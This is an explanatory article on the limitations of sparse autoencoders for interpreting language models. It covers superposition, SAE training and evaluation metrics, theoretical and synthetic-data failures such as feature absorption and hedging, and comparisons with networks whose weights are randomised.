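# Limitations of sparse autoencoder features: random artefacts, spurious correlations and single-layer analysis

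## What a sparse autoencoder does and how its features are judged

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, most often a language model. It reconstructs each snapshot of that activity using only a handful of active units out of thousands or millions. People or other language models then look at the text that activates a unit and label it, for example as "French text" or "legal terms". If the labels are right, they give a partial list of what the larger network represents. This prospect made the method central to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts that people can understand.

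### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. The embedding then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and it has the same number of dimensions from the first layer to the last. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions respectively.

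Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Halfway through the model, a token's vector therefore combines its original embedding, information from earlier tokens and everything the layers have computed so far. Researchers call this vector an activation. A standard SAE processes one activation at a time, from one token and one layer.

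### Superposition

Interpreting an activation neuron by neuron, with each number in the list treated as a unit of meaning, works poorly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

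Elhage, Olah and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed an explanation called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". A space of 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. If the network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and a reading along one picks up a little of the features that overlap with it. This interference does limited harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features are then rarely present together.

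Small networks trained on artificial data superpose their features. The evidence that language models do the same is less direct, and polysemantic neurons alone do not prove it, because they can occur without superposition. For example, if two features are at right angles to each other but 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

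Suppose that each activation really is a sum of a few directions from a large stock. Then it might be possible to recover the stock by searching for directions that rebuild all the activations, a few at a time. An SAE carries out this search. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the value of one latent, and a latent is active when its value is above zero. The decoder then builds the reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

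$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Every column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of one latent, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its value. The full set of these directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small over many millions of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

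The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty (an "L1" penalty), which grows with the total value of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets how much error to accept in exchange for sparser latents. Decoder directions usually have a fixed length of one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions, without making the latents any sparser. Training uses no labels or concepts.

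A small example shows the mechanism. Take activations with two dimensions and three directions of length one, 120 degrees apart, an arrangement that Shi and colleagues use to illustrate superposition. Rounded to two decimals:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Suppose only one feature is active, along $d_2$ with strength 2, so that $x = (-1,\ 1.73)$. The encoder uses the same three directions, with all biases at zero. The dot products of $x$ with these directions are −1, 2 and −1. ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0, so one latent is active, and the decoder returns $2d_2 = (-1,\ 1.73)$, which equals $x$ exactly. The three features interfere because they share two dimensions, but in this example the interference is negative, so ReLU removes it.

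The same SAE reconstructs the input less accurately when two features are active. If the first and second both have strength 1, then $x = (0.5,\ 0.87)$, the two latents are 0.5 each, and the reconstruction is $(0.25,\ 0.43)$, which has the same direction as $x$ but half the length. If all three features are active with equal strength, they add up to zero, so no decoder could distinguish this input from one with no active features.

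The penalty also makes latent values systematically too small, an effect known as shrinkage. In the example, with $\lambda = 0.4$, the exact one-latent reconstruction has a loss of 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.80. Lowering the latent from 2 to 1.8 introduces an error of 0.04 but cuts the penalty to 0.72, which reduces the total loss to 0.76.

Partly for this reason, later designs set latents to zero in different ways. The original ReLU design relies on the penalty to push latents to zero. TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI adopted in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each activation. BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ activations, so some tokens can use more latents than others. After training, it uses a fixed threshold instead.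 JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent its own learned threshold, leaves values above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values. The average number of active latents per token is called L0. It is typically between 20 and 200, even when the dictionary holds tens of thousands of latents.

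### Latents and features

The literature often uses "feature" for two different things. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the units of an SAE. Cunningham and colleagues separate the unknown "network features" from the "dictionary features" that training produces, and hope the dictionary features approximate the network features. Shi and colleagues reserve "feature" for the network and call the units of the SAE latents, because research still has to establish whether a latent corresponds to a feature.

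Each latent has a rule for when it fires and a direction that it writes, both of which are properties of the SAE. In the example above, a fourth dictionary direction at $(0.5,\ 0.87)$ would rebuild the two-feature activation exactly with one active latent, at a lower penalty than two latents of strength 1. Adding this latent would lower the loss, even though it matches neither of the two features. The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary in advance, so it is not a count of anything in the network.

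### Why the method drew interest

In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues reported that their latents were easier to describe, on average, than neurons, random directions or the components found by standard statistical methods, although the advantage shrank to almost nothing in the final layer. Some latents had a clear, specific role. For example, one fired on apostrophes, and removing its contribution mainly lowered the probability the model assigned to a following "s". A team at Anthropic published similar work on a small transformer the same year.

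Researchers began training SAEs on commercial models in 2024. Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and found latents that included one for "sycophantic praise". Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models, so researchers who couldn't afford to train their own SAEs could use the method. In 2025 Google released a second collection for the Gemma 3 family, which has since been used in papers such as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

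### Four tests

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare a dictionary with. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) point out in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that finding those features is the reason for training an SAE. Researchers therefore usually rely on proxy tests, four of which recur throughout the literature.

Explained variance measures reconstruction. It is one minus the SAE's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average activation, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the average. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet reached at least 65%. A related measure, loss recovered, puts the reconstruction back into the model in place of the activation and tracks how well the model still predicts the next token:

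$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $H^{*}$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is the loss with the activation set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2%, but GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

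Reconstruction and sparsity don't measure whether features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent each, yet reveal no structure. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), whose benchmark *SAEBench* applies eight tests to more than 200 SAEs, therefore treat good reconstruction at a given sparsity as necessary but not sufficient.

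Automated interpretability scores measure how well a written description predicts where a latent fires. Paulo and colleagues gave a language model 40 snippets of 32 tokens on which a latent was active and had it write a short description. A second model then received the description and other text. In detection, this model judges whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether the latent fires on those tokens. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports both scores as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct example ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

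A description that gets the tokens right and the contexts wrong may do well on fuzzing and noticeably worse on detection. Overly broad descriptions can score well under other methods too. Gao and colleagues recall a unit that fired only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" still earned a high score under an earlier method. The main claim of *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* is that choices in the pipeline dominate the variance of the scores. Even an accurate description covers only when the latent fires, and the network may not use the latent at all.

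Sparse probing starts with a concept, such as positive sentiment. Researchers collect examples with and without it, find the latents whose average values differ most between the two groups, and train a linear classifier on the best one, two or five. If a single latent gives high accuracy, it is nearly enough to tell the groups apart. Gao and colleagues, who ran a version of the test on 61 classification tasks, acknowledge that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. The test also cannot distinguish a latent for sentiment from one for something that merely correlates with sentiment in the chosen examples.

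Causal editing goes further by changing the latents and observing what the model does. The standard benchmark is *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). A model given "Paris is in the continent of" should answer "Europe". The experimenter runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo, copies the values of selected latents from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", and lets the model finish. If it now answers "Asia", the copied latents carry information about the continent that the model uses. The experimenter then makes the same edit in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should remain "French". The Cause score is the share of edits that change the intended attribute, the Isolation score is the share that leave other attributes unchanged, and the final score is the average of the two. For example, a method that changed the continent in 80% of cases and left other attributes unchanged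 in 60% would score 0.70.

In the *SAEBench* version, a trained mask selects which latents to copy. Success therefore shows that some selection of latents gives control over the attribute, but not that any one of them is the model's own unit for it. A low score is also ambiguous. Huang and colleagues point out that the model itself may not fully separate two attributes, in which case no method could.

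### Three questions about a latent

A latent that fires on court rulings, has an accurate description and does well in sparse probing may reflect only the data, rather than something the network learned. Text has structure before any network processes it. Some words are common, others tend to appear together, and the embeddings carry much of this structure into the residual stream. A latent that fires on a single word is easy to describe whether or not the network learned any use for it. This concern has some empirical support. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with part of their weights frozen at random values score close to fully trained ones on several tests.

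The same latent might also respond to a cue that accompanies the concept. Court rulings, for example, contain words like "plaintiff", numbered paragraphs and a formal style. In ordinary text these cues appear alongside legal reasoning, so a latent for any one of them would fire in nearly the same places as a latent for legal reasoning and could be given the same label. Telling them apart requires examples that contain only the cue or only the concept.

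A final question is whether a latent reflects a whole computation or only what is present at one layer. The SAE was trained on vectors from a single layer. If the network builds its representation of a legal argument over ten layers, an SAE trained on the fifth shows what is present there, but not where it came from or what later layers do with it. Researchers have built variants to address this, including transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, and crosscoders, whose latents span several layers.

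## Mathematical analysis and synthetic data: why good reconstruction can yield wrong features

The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not compare its latents with the network's own features. An SAE can therefore reach a low loss with wrong latents, and on some kinds of data the wrong latents give a lower loss than the right ones. Mathematical analysis can identify such data. Synthetic data also help, because the experimenter chooses the true features and can check whether the SAE found them.

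### Different dictionaries for the same data

Suppose that every activation combines one colour (red or blue) with one shape (square or triangle), and that each of the four properties has its own direction of length one, at right angles to the others. A dictionary with one latent per property reconstructs every activation exactly, using two active latents. A dictionary with one latent per combination, such as "red square", also has four latents and reconstructs every activation exactly, but uses only one active latent at a time.

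A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ can reach zero loss with either dictionary, so its training does not favour the real properties. The L1 penalty favours the combinations, because two latents of strength 1 add up to 2, while a single latent along a combined direction needs a strength of only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) mentions earlier work by Till on this problem, in which an SAE may create a "red triangle" latent in addition to "red" and "triangle".

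*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* points out that classical research on sparse dictionary learning had already shown that the true dictionary is non-identifiable without strong assumptions, meaning that even unlimited data could not determine it. Finding the best dictionary is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

More varied data can help. If red sometimes occurred without a shape, the four combination latents could not reconstruct it, because each adds a shape. But a larger dictionary could add a fifth latent for red alone and keep the four combination latents.

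### A stable cue and a varied behaviour

The sparsity penalty can also distort the result when the dictionary is perfect. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove this for a simple model of text in which a language model reasons step by step. Such text often contains a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", while the wording and the order of the steps vary from case to case. They write the activation as

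$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of the cue, and $g$ is a random vector spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, all orthogonal to $v_1$ and to one another. Each coordinate of $g$ is normal with mean zero and variance $1/(k-1)$, so the squared length of $g$ averages 1 for any $k$. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ set the strength of the two parts.

The dictionary $W$ contains exactly these $k$ directions. The latent values $z$ are those that minimise

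$$\|h - Wz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Because the directions are at right angles, this splits into $k$ separate problems. If $x_i$ is the coordinate of $h$ along direction $i$, the best $z_i$ minimises $(x_i - z_i)^2 + \lambda |z_i|$. For a positive $x_i$, setting the derivative to zero gives $z_i = x_i - \lambda/2$. If $x_i$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, the best value is zero. Negative coordinates behave the same way with the sign reversed. The penalty therefore shrinks the larger coordinates by $\lambda/2$, which is what lowered a latent from 2 to 1.8 in the earlier example.

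The cue has a single coordinate of size $a$, so it keeps $a - \lambda/2$. The coordinates of the varied part have a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, which falls as the number of directions grows, while the threshold stays at $\lambda/2$. The ratio of the threshold to this typical size is

$$u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Theorem 3.1 of the paper limits how much of the varied part survives, measured by its energy (the sum of its squared coordinates):

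$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\right] \le b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u} = b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density.

When $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and $k - 1 = 100$, the cue and the varied part start with the same average energy, 1. The cue keeps 0.8 of its size. Coordinates of the varied part have a typical size of 0.1 and the threshold is 0.2, so $u = 2$, and by the theorem at most 5.4% of their energy survives. An exact formula in the proof gives about 1.2%. On average only four or five of the 100 coordinates exceed the threshold, and each of those shrinks by 0.2.

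In the same formula, the share of energy that survives depends heavily on the number of directions. About 15% survives if the variation covers 25 directions, and less than 0.01% if it covers 400. A smaller penalty preserves more energy. With 100 directions, about 72% survives if the penalty is 0.04 instead of 0.4.

Some researchers look for "reasoning" latents by comparing each latent's average value on reasoning text and on other text. In the model, this comparison would pick out the cue latent, even though the varied part carried half of the original energy. The cue latent has a value of 0.8 on every reasoning text, while each of the other latents averages zero because its positive and negative values cancel out.

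Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK. If a TopK code keeps $K$ latents, the expected share of the varied part's energy that it captures is at most

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\,\bigl(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\bigr)$$

With 20 active latents, the bound is about 19% for 2,000 directions, but for 100 directions it exceeds 100%, so the theorem rules out nothing. The bound is informative only if the behaviour varies along far more directions than there are active latents.

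The model is greatly simplified. The dictionary is given and nothing is trained, so the theorem describes what the penalty does to an activation, not which directions an SAE would learn. All the directions are at right angles, so there is no superposition. The values of $z$ can also be negative, unlike those of SAE latents.

The most important assumption is that reasoning, apart from its cue, has no stable direction. If a network used one direction for all reasoning, that direction would behave like the cue in the theorem and would survive. Whether real networks have such a direction is an empirical question. Ma and colleagues call the value of the theory "motivational", and they also test latents from real models, which a later section covers.

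### Nested features and absorption

Some distortions come from how features occur together. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire where a more specific latent has taken over its role. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a latent that appears to track cities in the USA but does not fire on "New York" or "Detroit", where latents for those cities fire instead.

The sparsity penalty can favour the wrong features without making reconstruction worse. Let "US city" have direction $p$ and "New York" direction $c$, both of length one and at right angles. New York is always a US city, so an activation is either $p$ (some other city) or $p + c$. A faithful dictionary has latents along $p$ and $c$, and both fire on New York with strength 1. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the penalty is $0.4 \times (1 + 1) = 0.80$. Now suppose the second latent points along $p + c$ instead. It reconstructs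 New York with a strength of 1.41, and the "US city" latent does not need to fire. The penalty falls to $0.4 \times 1.41 \approx 0.57$, and the reconstruction is still exact.

The label "US cities" would then describe the general latent's decoder direction but not when the latent fires. The omissions would be hard to notice, because people usually label a latent from the texts on which it fires. Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows, since a larger dictionary has room for more specific latents. Absorption requires nested features, whereas the theorem of Ma and colleagues requires only that one part of the activation varies along many more directions than the other.

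### Correlated features and narrow dictionaries

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but causes another problem, which Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. If there are fewer latents than there are features, a latent for one feature also picks up part of another feature that tends to occur with it.

They demonstrated this with an SAE that had a single latent. The data contained two features, A and B, at right angles in a space of 50 dimensions. The result depended on how the two occurred together:

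| How A and B occur | What the single latent learns |
|---|---|
| Independently | A |
| B only when A is present | A plus some of B, about a quarter as much |
| B more often with A than without it | A plus some of B if the sparsity penalty is weak; A alone if it is strong |
| B less often with A than without it | A minus some of B, even if the penalty is strong |

The cause is the squared error. In one of their cases, A occurs alone in 30% of activations and together with B in 10%, and the rest are empty. A latent exactly along A reconstructs A perfectly but misses B whenever it occurs, for an average error of 0.10. The direction with the lowest error is tilted about 17 degrees from A towards B, with an average error of 0.07. It reconstructs neither kind of activation exactly, but squared error penalizes one large mistake more than several small ones.

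When features A and B were merely correlated, an SAE with two latents learned both correctly. Hedging therefore depends on the dictionary being too small. Chanin and colleagues consider dictionaries for language models almost certain to be too small, since even very wide ones seem to miss features.

To look for hedging in real models, they trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, added 64 latents to each, and continued training both the extended and the original versions. If the old latents had been hedging, the new ones should take over the parts that did not belong to them, and the old decoder directions should shift more along the new ones than along random directions. They did, and on Gemma-2-2B the effect was largest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer but still present at 65,536, the largest size in the study. In one case, the new latent fired on CSS style sheets in web pages,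 and the old latent whose decoder shifted most along the new direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets.

Changing the dictionary size therefore reduces either hedging or absorption but increases the other. The Matryoshka SAE has the same problem. It divides the dictionary into nested groups of latents, from a small first group up to the full dictionary, and each group must reconstruct the activation by itself. This discourages absorption, because a general latent in the first group can't rely on a specific latent in a later one. But the first group is in effect a narrow SAE, so it hedges. Chanin and colleagues obtained nearly correct latents in a small artificial example by adjusting the weight of each group in the loss, though they do not expect a single setting to work for all features.

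### The wrong number of active latents

The average number of active latents, or L0, also matters. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes an artificial data set in which 11 features are active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned them exactly. With an L0 of 5, it mixed correlated features, which affected every latent. With an L0 of 18, it learned many correct latents but also some mixtures. On another data set with a true L0 of 2, an SAE mixed correlated features even with an L0 of 1.8.

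It would be natural to choose the L0 that gives the best reconstruction for its sparsity, or to allow more latents until the error is small. An experiment by Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, shows how badly the second approach can go. Bal trained a small network to squeeze 32 features into 8 dimensions. Each feature was present in 5% of inputs. The network dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on its activations, and counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

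| Active latents allowed ($k$) | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |

The SAE with the highest error, about 34 times the lowest, was the only one to recover every feature. On average only about one of the 22 features is present at a time, so this SAE's setting, $k = 4$, was also the closest to the true number. With a language model, nobody knows the true number, and reconstruction error can't show whether the researcher chose the right L0.

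### Recovering thousands of known features

These examples do not show whether an SAE finds the true features once the obvious obstacles are removed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a larger test. The figures here come from the paper's current version, whose results differ from those in its February 2026 abstract. The data had 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. The features were independent, so there were no correlations to exploit. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true values.

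When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a decoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK's success shows that the features could be learned from these data. The paper attributes this success to the hard limit on active latents for each activation, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

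The second test used long-tailed feature frequencies, which are closer to those of real text. The most common features were active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about 3 per million. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

These percentages count every feature equally, however common it is. Under the stated distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE that finds only the common features therefore captures a larger share of the activity than of the features, but it would still be of little use to someone looking for a rare concept.

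The paper argues that more realistic data would only make the task harder, since real features are correlated. But its data probably have more interference between features than real activations do, which makes them harder in that respect. With 20 features of equal strength active along random directions in 100 dimensions, a reading along one feature's direction contains interference of about 0.44 times that feature's strength. With 100 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the figure would be about 0.21. TopK's advantage may also be specific to this setup. On real activations, TopK SAEs with parts frozen at random values came close to fully trained ones, and the same was true of the other designs.

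### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger and more realistic synthetic dataset. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. Some features are correlated, and 10,880 features form trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The interference is close to the Gemma-2-2B figure above. The benchmark's standard SAE has only 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs trained on real models also have fewer latents than the model has features.

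They matched each latent to the true feature closest to its decoder direction and measured how well its firing detected that feature. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of firings that are correct) and recall (the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent catches), with 1 being perfect. The best SAE design, Matryoshka, scored about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The comparison is uneven because SAEs are trained without labels, but it shows that the activations contained enough information to do better. Raising the L0 improved recall but reduced precision, so no setting maximised both.

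The clearest case of good reconstruction with wrong features came from Matching Pursuit SAEs. These select latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution from the activation and choosing the next to fit what is left. They had the highest explained variance of the five designs but poor latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then packed the same features into fewer dimensions, which increases the overlap between them. Explained variance fell for the other designs but rose for Matching Pursuit, even though its latents matched the true features less well. The more flexible encoder was using accidental overlaps between directions to rebuild the activation. Stronger correlations between features had a similar but milder effect across designs, raising explained variance and slightly lowering F1.

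Every feature in SynthSAEBench is a direction by construction. SAE failures on the benchmark therefore can't be explained by saying that the network may not store its features as directions, which is a common defence when SAEs fail on language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs and their training are at fault. However, part of the failure comes from using a dictionary a quarter of the size of the feature set, which makes hedging likely. They regard this as a realistic condition that better designs should handle. They also acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, amount of correlation or degree of overlap for a real model, so the benchmark's exact scores do not apply to real models.

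It is also unclear which design is best. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes its own run on SynthSAEBench, in which TopK came first and Matryoshka last. With 100 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found the best latents in Matryoshka SAEs, though they did not test plain TopK. The two papers used different scores and training settings, which may explain the disagreement. In the *Sanity Checks* run, designs with better reconstruction also tended to recover features better. But BatchTopK explained 89% of the variance with an average similarity of only 0.49, so good reconstruction did not guarantee good feature recovery.

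### Correct directions with wrong values

Most of these tests check whether the decoder directions are right, but a latent with the right direction can still give the wrong value. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) studies when an SAE recovers the values of the true features. It assumes that the features are independent and that overlapping features point in opposite directions or form regular polygons, as in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The SAE has no biases or sparsity penalty, and its encoder uses the same directions as its decoder. Under these assumptions, the true directions give the lowest possible reconstruction error, but the latent values can still be far from the true feature values.

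In one example, three features share two dimensions. One has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second dimension. The features have values $f = (0.5,\ 1.0,\ 0.8)$. The opposing features partly cancel, so the activation is $x = (0.5,\ 0.2)$. An SAE with the correct directions produces the latents $z = (0.5,\ 0.2,\ 0)$, which reconstruct $x$ with zero error. But the latent for the strongest feature is 0.2 instead of 1.0, and the latent for the feature it opposes is 0 instead of 0.8.

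Cui and colleagues derive a formula for this gap. If the columns of $W$ are the feature directions, then

$$\underbrace{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}_{\text{error on the activation}} - \underbrace{\|f - z\|^2}_{\text{error on the features}} = (f - z)^\top (W^\top W - I)(f - z)$$

The matrix $W^\top W - I$ measures how much the features overlap, and it is zero if they are all at right angles. In the example, the error on the activation is 0 and the error on the features is $0.8^2 + 0.8^2 = 1.28$. Better training could not close this gap, because the activation contains only the difference between the opposing features, so the values 1.0 and 0.8 produce the same activation as 0.2 and 0.

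Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every activation contains at most one feature. If the dictionary also has as many latents as features, the correct solution is the only one. A language model's activations presumably contain many features at once, so they do not meet the sparsity condition. This condition matters most for features that overlap, and in the example, the feature with its own dimension is recovered exactly. For less sparse data, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that mix many features, and report that this made latents easier to interpret.

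The theorem concerns feature values, so it is compatible with TopK's 99.9% recovery of feature directions when 20 features were active at a time.

Bal tested the practical effect of this difference in a small network with 22 features. For each feature, he removed the contribution of the latent with the closest decoder direction and checked whether the network's output changed. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 latents had no effect because they never fired when their feature was present. In a degraded SAE, 17 had no effect. Some of these latents had almost the same direction as their feature, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9998.

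In the well-trained SAE, the cause was pairs of features that point in opposite directions. Bal's measure of similarity ignored the sign, as is common, so a latent for one feature of the pair also counted as a match for the other. But a latent can't be negative, so it fires on only one of them. A researcher could still change the network's output for the other feature by moving the activation along the latent's direction, even though the latent could not detect that feature. A comparison that kept the sign should expose such cases. In the degraded SAE, a further cause was that other latents filled the few active places.

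This study is small. It was done by one independent researcher, and its main results concern 22 features in an artificial network with 8 dimensions. Bal also examined a published SAE for GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, using 83 concepts he wrote himself. Only 7 concepts had a closely matching latent, and 1 of those latents had no effect. Seven latents are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models. A few decoder directions were also the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, which suggests that choosing the nearest latent can produce a label even when the dictionary has no latent for the concept.

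## Sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights

Researchers can count the features that an SAE has recovered from synthetic data, but not from a real language model. They can instead remove what the model has learned and check whether SAE scores fall. The usual method is to replace the network's weights with random numbers, run the same text through it, and train and score a new SAE on the resulting activations. The random network serves as a null model, a comparison case without the learned structure.

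Suppose 80% of the latents from a trained network receive an accurate description. If only 20% of the latents from a random network do, an accurate description is some evidence that the SAE has found something the trained network learned. If the random network also reaches 80%, an accurate description is equally likely with or without learning, so it is no evidence of learning. The random network still receives real text, has the same architecture and usually starts from one fixed vector per token, so its high score must come from these sources or from the SAE itself.

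Two very different sets of latents can have the same average score, so equal scores do not show that the latents are alike. A null model also tests only for the effect of what it removes. Randomizing the network's weights removes what the network learned, whereas other baselines keep the trained network and freeze parts of the SAE at random values.

### A one-layer model with shuffled weights

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), an Anthropic team's first paper on SAEs, compared SAEs trained on a small one-layer transformer with SAEs trained on a randomized null model. The main SAE had 4,096 latents and reconstructed the activity of the layer's 512 neurons, not the residual stream. To create the null model, the team shuffled the entries within each weight matrix, which kept the values but scrambled their arrangement.

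Many latents from the shuffled model fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the team found no interpretation of these that made much sense.

The automated score did not reflect this difference. Anthropic's Claude 2 wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict how strongly the latent would fire on tokens in new text snippets. The score was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The latents of the shuffled model had the higher median score.

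The single-token latents explain this result. Bricken and colleagues counted a latent as single-token if the same token activated it most strongly in all 20 snippets from the top of its activation range. The shuffled model had more of these latents, and they fired more consistently on the same token, even at their weakest. Descriptions of such latents, such as "fires on the word 'nature'", are easy to write and apply. Among the remaining latents, the trained model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as badly as ordinary neurons.

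Two other tests favoured the trained model. In the first, a person rated latents on a 14-point scale. Some latents from the shuffled model scored zero, and the rest scored below those of the trained model. But up to 3 of the 14 points depended on whether a latent's effect on the model's output made sense. The shuffled model's latents received none of these points, so the scale was partly biased against that model.

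In the second test, which concerned only the output, Claude read a latent's description and judged which next tokens the latent would make more likely. Median accuracy was 0.74 for latents of the trained model, 0.53 for its neurons and 0.50, the same as guessing, for latents of the shuffled model. An SAE learns only from activations, without access to what the network does with them afterwards. Bricken and colleagues therefore argue that when a latent's effects on the output make sense, this must come from the model and not from the text.

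### Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (January 2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues extended the comparison to models with many layers. They studied five Pythia models, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The paper was published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

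For each model they compared the trained network with three randomised versions and a control:

| Version | Token embeddings | Layers | Same vector each time a token occurs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned | Yes |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Random | Yes |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | Random | Random | Yes |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training | Yes |
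| Control | New random vector at each occurrence | Learned | No |

The re-randomised versions replace each original weight matrix with normally distributed random numbers that have the same mean and variance. The step 0 version uses the weights the Pythia developers saved before training, which can differ greatly in magnitude from the trained weights.

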